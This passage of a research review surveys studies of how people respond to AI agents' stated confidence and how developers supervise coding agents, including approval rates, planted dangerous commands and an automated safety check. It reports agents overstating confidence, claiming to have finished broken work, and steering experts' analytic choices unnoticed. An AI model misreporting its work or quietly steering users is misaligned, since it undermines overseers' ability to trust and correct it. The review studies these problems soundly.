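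Tatasciore and colleagues found no such benefit. In their experiment, 131 students each assigned uncrewed vehicles to 200 missions, helped by a program that recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. Some students also saw a confidence label on each recommendation. Recommendations labeled "highly confident" were right 90% of the time, and those labeled "somewhat confident" were right 60% of the time. The labels were perfectly calibrated, and the counts of right and wrong recommendations at each level imply an AUROC of 0.70.

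| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 88% | 73% |
| With labels, all missions | 89% | 72% |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |

The students accepted more of the program's advice when it was labeled highly confident, which helped when the advice was right and hurt when it was wrong. Overall, the two groups made the right choice on about 84% and 85% of missions.

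The labels could help only a little, because the students could work out the answer themselves in the 25 seconds they had for each mission. They got 82% to 84% right in practice rounds without the program. With labels, they were right on about 88% of the "highly confident" missions. Accepting every recommendation on those missions would have raised that to 90%, and their overall score by only about a point. Stated confidence can help more when people can't easily check the answer, as with the pilots, and many people who delegate to agents can't easily check either.

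### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may also treat advice differently because it comes from a machine. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

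In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters.

These results are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly tested people who hadn't. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the same sequence in automation generally, with people first assuming that a machine is perfect, then quickly losing trust once it errs. One pilot said that a single mistake by an automatic ground-collision avoidance system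 would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

Whether people prefer AI to humans also depends on the task. Xin Qin and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the task didn't need tailoring to an individual. Otherwise they tended to prefer humans. Delegators are therefore likely to start out favourable to an agent that repairs code and warier of one that advises on a medical treatment, regardless of how often either agent succeeds.

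### What carries over to agents

The finding that seems most likely to carry over to AI agents is that people rely on stated confidence when they can't see results. This requires only that they lack better evidence, and delegators often lack it. An agent's work is also slow to check. A participant in a judge-adviser experiment can learn a person's true weight in a second, while an engineer may need an hour to find the flaw in a patch. She is more like the participants who had to pay for feedback than like Tenney and colleagues' participants, who learned of the witness's mistake for free. She should therefore expect to check confident reports too rarely, and could guard against this by choosing some checks at random before she sees the agent's confidence.

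The loss of credibility after an error may protect delegators less than it protects people who take human advice. A consultant who has been confidently wrong in front of a client has a reason to be more careful next time. An agent usually has no memory of the failure and loses nothing by it. Its provider has a reputation to protect, but one user's lost trust hardly affects that reputation. The user still benefits from being more sceptical, but can't count on this to make the agent report more carefully next time.

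Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. An early opinion of a human adviser often stays roughly accurate, but an opinion of an agent can persist after an update has made the agent better or worse.

The weight of advice suits agents less well because an engineer can't average her own patch with the agent's, the way a judge can settle on a number between two estimates. She has to accept the agent's patch, reject it or inspect it. The measure still applies to her estimate of the chance of success, as in the example of the 90% report. Experiments with AI confidence scores more closely resemble her decision about the patch. In one, Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles.

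## How do people respond to an AI's stated confidence, and do they learn to correct it?

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) used their 20 logic puzzles to test how closely people follow an AI's stated confidence. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw an AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten of the puzzles.

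On eight puzzles the label was helpful, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy on these by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels calibrated, but they varied something closer to discrimination.

The study reports odds, which convert to these percentages:

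| AI's answer | Stated confidence | What happened to people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 65% of the wrong ones became right |
| Right | Low | 14% of the wrong ones became right |
| Wrong | High | 32% of the right ones became wrong |
| Wrong | Low | 12% of the right ones became wrong |

The same good advice was therefore almost five times as effective when it was given with high confidence. Some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves, since everyone saw the same ones in the same order. The 2-point gain also understates how harmful misleading confidence could be. People in a pilot study got only about 26% of the puzzles right alone, so bad advice had few right answers to turn wrong. A skilled engineer would get more right alone, so bad advice could do more damage.

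Participants rated the advice for usefulness on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, while advice with helpful confidence labels scored only slightly higher than advice with misleading ones (2.21 against 2.09). A company that tuned its agent to please users could therefore raise its ratings more by making the agent sound sure than by making its confidence informative.

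### Overconfidence, underconfidence and warnings

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied an AI whose confidence was consistently too high or too low. They asked 126 people which of three American cities a photograph showed. People working alone got about 65% right. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, participants judged 30 more without being told whether they were right.

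In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers used the practice round to tell participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also showed them the result of each practice task and gave them the AI's overall accuracy at the end.

| Average stated confidence | Help in practice | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
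| 60% | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

Misuse here means switching to a wrong suggestion, and disuse means not switching to a correct one. The disuse rates look high, probably because they include photographs where the participant already agreed with the AI.

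Without help, people lost about 40% of the benefit they could have had from the AI when it was overconfident by ten points, and slightly more when it was underconfident by ten points. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident.

After the warning and feedback, about three quarters of people recognised the error. Misuse of the overconfident AI fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. People had lost some trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the AI was still right 70% of the time.

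Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions also fell, from 5.0 to 4.4, when Li and colleagues told participants that it was more accurate than it claimed. People seem to have treated any fault in the confidence figures as a reason to trust the AI less in general.

The warnings also gave people little help in working out how much to adjust the AI's stated confidence. To explain overconfidence, the researchers described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Similarly, an engineer who hears only that her agent is overconfident knows which way to correct its reports but not how far, so she can easily overcorrect. Telling her that the agent is right 70% of the time when it claims 80% confidence might work better, but Li and colleagues didn't test that. Their results also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback.

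### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the chances of conditions from chest X-rays. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers scored the radiologists' estimates by how closely they agreed with those of five experienced specialists.

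The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities didn't improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it. Seeing its probabilities made them more accurate when the AI was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. It also helped when the radiologists were unsure themselves and did harm when they were confident.

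Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they double counted information by treating those estimates as independent of their own. In the researchers' model, double counting can make the AI harmful, but giving it too little weight can't do so by itself, because even a small adjustment is in the right direction.

Suppose half of a group of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also gives 80%, because of the same shadow. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. She should stay at 80%, because the estimate adds no new evidence. An engineer makes the same mistake if she sees that a patch passes its tests, then becomes more confident in it because the agent reports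 90% confidence based on those same tests.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. If radiologists learned to combine the information correctly, many more cases would be better handled by a radiologist with the AI's estimate.

Other studies suggest that radiologists might learn when to believe an AI. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), AI support made radiologists more accurate and brought their own confidence closer to their accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists using an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs during ordinary clinical work. Their rate of disagreement with the AI fell sharply soon after it was introduced, then levelled off. This could mean that they learned when to believe it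 or that they stopped questioning it.

### What a bare verdict does

Many agents give no probability and just say that the work is done. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to such verdicts without probabilities. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) Their 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. An AI then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimates. The AI was right 76% of the time, while the participants' first estimates favored the correct answer 61% of the time.

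People left 79% of their estimates unchanged. They moved most when the AI contradicted a strong belief, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. A simple rule fits the average response well: people keep an estimate that is already on the AI's side of 50%, and otherwise move it a little over halfway to 50%. For example, a participant who thought there was a 10% chance that someone was over 21, and then heard the AI say "over 21", would move to about 32%. The pattern was the same among participants who had learned the AI's accuracy and error rates beforehand, although individuals varied a good deal.

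Under this rule, an agent's claim to have finished most affects the people who doubt it most. An engineer who gave a patch a 10% chance of working would raise that to 32% when the agent wrote "success". If the agent writes "success" every time, as two of the designs in Advani's tests did, she should stay at 10%.

### Choosing between answers in the trivia tournament

Experienced players in the trivia tournament described earlier took much less notice of stated confidence. Gor and colleagues recorded 1,440 adoption choices on the bonus questions. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted what teams said when they revised an answer. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 55% of revisions, their own knowledge in 35%, and a confidence score in only 2%. Scores they didn't mention may have influenced them, but they had good reason to disregard the scores. When people and AI disagreed,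 choosing an answer by its stated confidence worked little better than chance. Different people had built the agents in different ways, so one agent's 90% didn't mean the same as another's.

The teams still did very well. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 43% for their first answers and 59% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases and missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct one.

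Most of the teams' mistakes came from agreement on a wrong answer. If one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. If both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time. Agreement usually indicated a correct answer in this tournament, but the coding models described earlier were usually wrong when they agreed.

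In one case, a team did better by looking at the AIs' reasons. One AI agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player preferred the second AI's explanation because it cited the text of the question, so the team switched to that answer, which was correct.

Stated confidence also made little difference in a smaller study. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic problems from a law-school entrance test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, compared with 47% for those who also saw its probabilities for every option. The probabilities didn't significantly improve results on visual puzzles either. With 20 people per group, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

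### Deciding whether to let an AI act

People have to decide whether to delegate before they see an AI's stated confidence in its answer, so they rely on what they already believe about the AI. In the tournament, the delegation choice was whether to mute an AI teammate on the quick-fire questions. Gor and colleagues recorded 387 of these choices and estimated how each game would have gone if people had chosen differently.

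Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. They achieved 79% of the gain that someone who knew every question and answer in advance could have achieved. The ninth, a strong team, muted its AIs too readily and lost points they would have won.

The timing was much worse. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, and 73% came late, often after the AI had already lost the team points. The 18% that came early missed the best moment by more, about ten questions on average in a 20-question game. Some lateness was unavoidable because teams reacted mainly to an AI's recent accuracy, so they had to see mistakes before muting it.

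A team lost five points for a wrong interruption. A bad change to a live login service could do an engineer far more harm, so she can't safely learn in the same way. She would do better to start with the agent "muted" and extend its permissions as its record grows.

People also weigh an AI's ability against their own. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured people's confidence in both in an experiment with 240 participants. The tasks were checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures, with ten items of each. For every item, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and reported, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves. The AI stated no confidence. It was right on 30% of the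 grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures.

Believing the AI was more accurate made people more likely to delegate, and being more confident in themselves made them less likely. By the study's estimates, if someone had a 50% chance of delegating, believing the AI to be 10 points more accurate would raise that chance to about 55%, and being 10 points more self-confident would lower it to about 46%. If both rose by 10 points, the effects would nearly cancel out. Cohen and colleagues found that self-confidence had a similar effect on whether people accepted an AI answer that conflicted with their own. The odds of accepting it fell by 42% with each one-point rise in self-confidence on a five-point scale.

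The case for delegating depends on the engineer's own success rate as well as the agent's, so it makes sense to consider both. The engineer may be wrong about either one, and Biswas and colleagues found that people were slow to correct their beliefs about the AI. After each result, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as their own starting assumptions implied. If one failure should have lowered someone's estimate by 10 points, it typically lowered it by about 5.

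Beliefs about the AI also carried over between unrelated tasks. People who rated the AI 30 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 9 points higher at the start of the next. An engineer who has seen an agent write excellent documentation may therefore trust it too much when first asking it to fix a security flaw.

### Learning to read a distorted signal

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct an AI's stated confidence. Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched moving coloured dots for one second, saw the AI's answer for the most common colour and its stated confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. They learned the result immediately and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The dots were actually split equally between the colours, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

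The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence was distorted differently in each. The typical figures below follow from the distributions the researchers used.

| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
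| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the start and 19% by the end, when they still accepted 92% of its right answers. This is a better outcome than Li and colleagues got from their warnings, which reduced misuse but increased disuse.

People had much more trouble with the reversed signal. In that group, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

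To explain how people learn, Li and Steyvers use the same straight line in log-odds as the discount described earlier, with an intercept $b$ and a slope $w$. Here the line describes how a person reads the AI's confidence, so $b$ is their baseline trust and $w$ is their sensitivity to differences in confidence. Suppose the AI states a confidence of $s$, and the person takes this to mean a chance $v$ of being right. The outcome $g$ is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong. The person then adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise, $g-v$:

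$$b \leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,(g-v), \qquad w \leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\text{logit}(s).$$

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning. The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of each adjustment, and they can differ between successes and failures.

By the model's estimates, people started with an average baseline trust ($b$) of 0.60 and sensitivity ($w$) of 0.69, so they took a stated 50% to mean 65% and a stated 90% to mean 89%. If the overconfident AI then states 90% and is wrong, the surprise is −0.89. With that group's learning rates, 0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$, baseline trust falls to 0.19 and sensitivity to 0.59. The person would then read the next 90% as 82% and the next 50% as 55%. A confident mistake therefore mainly lowered trust at all levels of stated confidence.

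Seeing the AI be confident and correct mainly made people more sensitive to its stated confidence. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, $b$ had fallen to −1.9 and $w$ had risen to about 2.8, so people read a stated 50% as about 13%, 70% as 62%, and 90% as 99%. They had correctly learned that this AI was likely to be wrong when it stated 50% and very likely to be right when it stated 90%.

With the reversed signal, successful learners ended with a slope of −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a warning. The others ended with a slope of about zero; they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but hadn't learned to treat it as a warning. After the AI made a mistake, successful learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as the others.

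### How much of this learning carries over to agents

The dots task was unusually easy to learn from because the AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers almost perfectly. Its AUROC was above 0.99 by the researchers' own distributions, and someone who used the confidence perfectly would have judged 97% of trials correctly. The coding agents described earlier had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64. With an AUROC of 0.58, the figure for GPT-5.2-Codex's finished patches, even a perfect learner in the dots task would have been right only about 56% of the time.

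A weak signal also takes far longer to learn. If an agent succeeds on 35% of its tasks, an engineer would need to see about 450 outcomes to have an 80% chance of telling an AUROC of 0.58 from random guessing. She is unlikely to see that many before the provider replaces the model, and she can't keep track of them in her head.

Learning how often the agent fails is easier than learning whether its stated confidence predicts success. Fifty outcomes are enough to estimate a 35% success rate to within about 13 points. A delegator who sees results can therefore learn how much to trust an agent overall well before she learns whether it succeeds more often when it states 90% confidence than when it states 70%. If the agent's confidence carries no information, she would be right to trust its reports equally at every confidence level, as the people who failed to learn the reversed signal did.

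An engineer who delegates to an agent often doesn't see the results soon, or at all. Participants in the dots task, by contrast, learned the right answer immediately every time. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. The results with city photographs support this, since few people who got no feedback recognised that the AI was overconfident. A flaw in a patch may take weeks to appear, and by then the engineer may have forgotten what the agent said about the patch, in which case she can't use the flaw to adjust how she reads the agent's confidence.

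Unnoticed failures distort what a user learns about an agent, just as they distort a log. If she noticed only half of the failures among GPT-5.2-Codex's finished patches, about two thirds of the patches would look successful to her, which is close to the agent's average estimate of 73%. She could then conclude that a badly overconfident agent is nearly calibrated, even if she learned from every result she saw.

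Unlike the participants, who had no way to judge the dots themselves, the engineer can read the patch and run it. She could also recreate the conditions in which people learned well, with the immediate and complete feedback that everyday delegation lacks. If her team has private records of bugs it has already fixed and tested, she can have the agent attempt 50 of them, write down her own estimate after reading each confidence report, and then run the tests straight away.

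## How do people supervise agents in real work?

The experiments described so far showed people an AI's stated confidence and recorded what they did next. Logs from real work rarely include both. A coding agent's log usually records which actions the user approved, when she interrupted and what she corrected, but not how confident the agent said it was, whether she believed it, or whether the work was right. Researchers would need all of this information for the same tasks to measure how well delegators discount an agent's stated confidence.

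The logs can still show when people look closely at an agent's work and when they approve it without doing so. This matters because an engineer who discounts an agent's confidence and decides to check its patch gains nothing if she then just clicks a button to approve it.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

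Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in instead of approving each action. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many errors users missed.

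Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their cause. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Doubt expressed by the agent was not among the common reasons.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are indirect reports of confidence, because they signal that the agent is unsure how to proceed. This suggests that it can tell hard tasks from easy ones to some degree, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

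People are less involved when the work is hard. Anthropic examined agents that other companies had built on its models and found signs of human involvement in 87% of their actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people who delegate long, difficult tasks depend more on the agent's own reports.

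### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of commands if one in 100 were dangerous. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to plant a dangerous command and see whether users reject it.

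In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers each got one prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. They rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate was about 17% for commands shown early in a session and about 5% for those shown after 50 or more prompts. Some of that difference may be due to which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click through quickly get there sooner.

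The article argues for an alternative called auto mode, in which a separate AI check blocks risky actions and lets the others proceed. It blocked 89% of the same commands:

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

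Anthropic was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in manual review looking bad. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer protecting her own database might read more carefully. The figures also don't show how often auto mode blocks safe commands, and a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous one. But the gap is very large, and developers who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would still miss more than half of them.

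Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

A check that catches so little takes a lot of time for what it achieves. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the engineer spends five seconds answering each prompt. If she catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, she will spend about ten hours answering about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous one she stops.

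Many users have already cut down on permission prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still see.

### Reviewing code and approving actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of the seven kinds without close review.

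Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

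Developers who knew of the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action.

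Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. If so, permission prompts that preview a command's effects might work better, but the researchers leave this for future studies to test.

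The survey also asked how much freedom developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. The earlier calculations imply that an engineer should give an agent more freedom where it succeeds more often or where failures do less harm. Individual developers may be doing this, since the remaining 70% includes how each developer's choices vary across kinds of work. But developers don't seem to agree on which kinds of work agents should have more freedom in.

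These are self-reports from volunteers, and approving a familiar, harmless action without studying it can be sensible. But the developers had reason to be wary, since 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Half still admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### Where attention goes

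People seem to pay more attention to what an agent is trying to do than to its individual commands. The developers' most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command. The high rejection rate for plans fits this pattern. Anthropic says that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy and sometimes tune out repeated prompts.

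A plan is also easier to judge than a long shell command, because the engineer knows what she wants better than the agent does but may not know what the command will do. Users rejected 39% of plans, but that doesn't show that they caught the bad ones. Some of the rejected plans may have been sound but not what the user had in mind, and users may have approved others that were badly flawed. A test with planted flaws, like the one with dangerous commands, would help settle this.

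Fewer prompts may not be enough to make people attentive, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The engineer should therefore approve the few hard-to-undo actions herself, ask the agent to explain what each will change, and leave the rest to automatic rules. Anthropic promotes auto mode but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

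The same probably applies to confidence reports. If an agent gives a confidence percentage for each of 100 steps, the engineer is likely to stop reading them. She is more likely to read a single estimate that comes with the plan or the finished work.

### Judgement calls

An agent may largely determine what people choose, even when they consider the decision carefully. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports a randomised trial with 50 specialists in inferring cause and effect from data. Each used Claude Code to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended either extending the programme to all farms or ending it.

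The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measuring yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- comparing farms by adjusting for their differences or by comparing their changes over time
- assessing all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- weighting farms by their production or counting them equally

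In a study described in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip secretly decided which option the participant's agent would favour for each choice. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's support therefore raised the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points, from 14% to 86%. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the choices. Participants would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those would have matched the agent's preference by luck, which gives 72 + 14 = 86.

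Having an opinion beforehand gave participants limited protection against the agent's influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

A fifth coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent would favour. This moved the recommendations by only 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier technical choices.

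Afterwards, participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and over half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Asking delegators how much an agent influenced them would therefore miss much of its influence.

The trial measured deference rather than error, because both options were defensible. An analyst with no strong preference can reasonably accept a good argument. The agent may even have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, the agent helped people avoid mistakes while making many of their choices for them.

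Relying on the same agent makes people's judgments less independent. If a thousand analysts use models with the same preference, their agreement will look like strong confirmation even though much of it comes from that preference. An engineer who asks a colleague for a second opinion has the same problem if the colleague consults the same agent.

Discounting an agent's stated confidence can't correct for a choice between two defensible options, because neither option can be recorded as a success or a failure. The analyst can instead check whether the choice changes the conclusions. Turner wants to be able to explain how they would differ under the alternatives. If the programme looks worthwhile by one measure and not by the other, the people deciding its future need to know.

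The 86% applies to an agent instructed to favour one side, so it doesn't show how often ordinary agents push users towards an option. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick points out, so the plan is a weaker safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the results.

### Delegating more and understanding less

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists attempt a data-science assignment that a large American software company had used in hiring. Participants had 30 minutes and a coding agent, and said what they were thinking as they worked. The agent's usual solution to the assignment was invalid.

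Participants had to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data didn't record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute for that record. Without intervention, the agent built the substitute from the same information it then used for prediction. For example, it might count everyone who attended few meetings as having left, and then "predict" departures from the number of meetings attended. The resulting model appears more than 90% accurate, but that figure is almost meaningless. Of the 15 participants who presented a trained model, 11 submitted one with this error.

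People who delegated more finished more of the assignment but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. People with more data-science expertise more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's output, and finished less. Some of this trade-off comes from the time limit, since job applicants had several days to do the assignment.

Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was also only weakly related to how involved they stayed, so a manager can't rely on what staff say about how they use agents. The study had only 20 participants, so Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

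A novice who sees 90% accuracy and no error messages would log this failure as a success. The random checks described earlier would correct her log only if someone with the relevant expertise did them.

### Outside software

Most of this evidence comes from software and data analysis, where agents are most common. In February 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic notes that people can run code to see if it works, but checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so trust could grow more slowly in those fields. The sample included agents that retrieved patients' records and traded cryptocurrency without supervision, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

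People do bring serious matters to AI in other fields. Anthropic let researchers at Stanford University analyse a large set of Claude conversations from April and May 2026. In over half, people delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo, most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. They usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. That shows some involvement, but someone can reword legal advice without checking whether it is correct. Claude classified the conversations, and nobody could read them to check its classifications.

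Several of the 17 scientists interviewed for Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) said they checked AI answers against the original papers. The interviews also covered the need to know which sources an agent had left out and whether it had followed the requested method. But the survey and the think-aloud study both give reason to doubt that people's checking matches their stated standards.

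The clearest benefit comes from computer security. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps analysts review emails reported as possible scams. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as analysts without it, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Part of the gain in efficiency came from the order in which the agent presented the emails, which, like the graded alarms described earlier, lets analysts deal with the most suspicious cases first. Microsoft sells the agent and ran the trial, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

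Delegators can learn less about supervision from medical research. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested clinicians on patient cases in an online experiment. The blood clot study described earlier followed radiologists in ordinary clinical work, but their AI only marked possible clots. Neither study shows how a doctor supervises an agent that carries out a multi-step task, and none of the studies here shows how a banker does. A hospital or bank that adopts agents would need to measure how well its own staff supervise them, for example by planting known errors in test cases and counting how many the staff catch.

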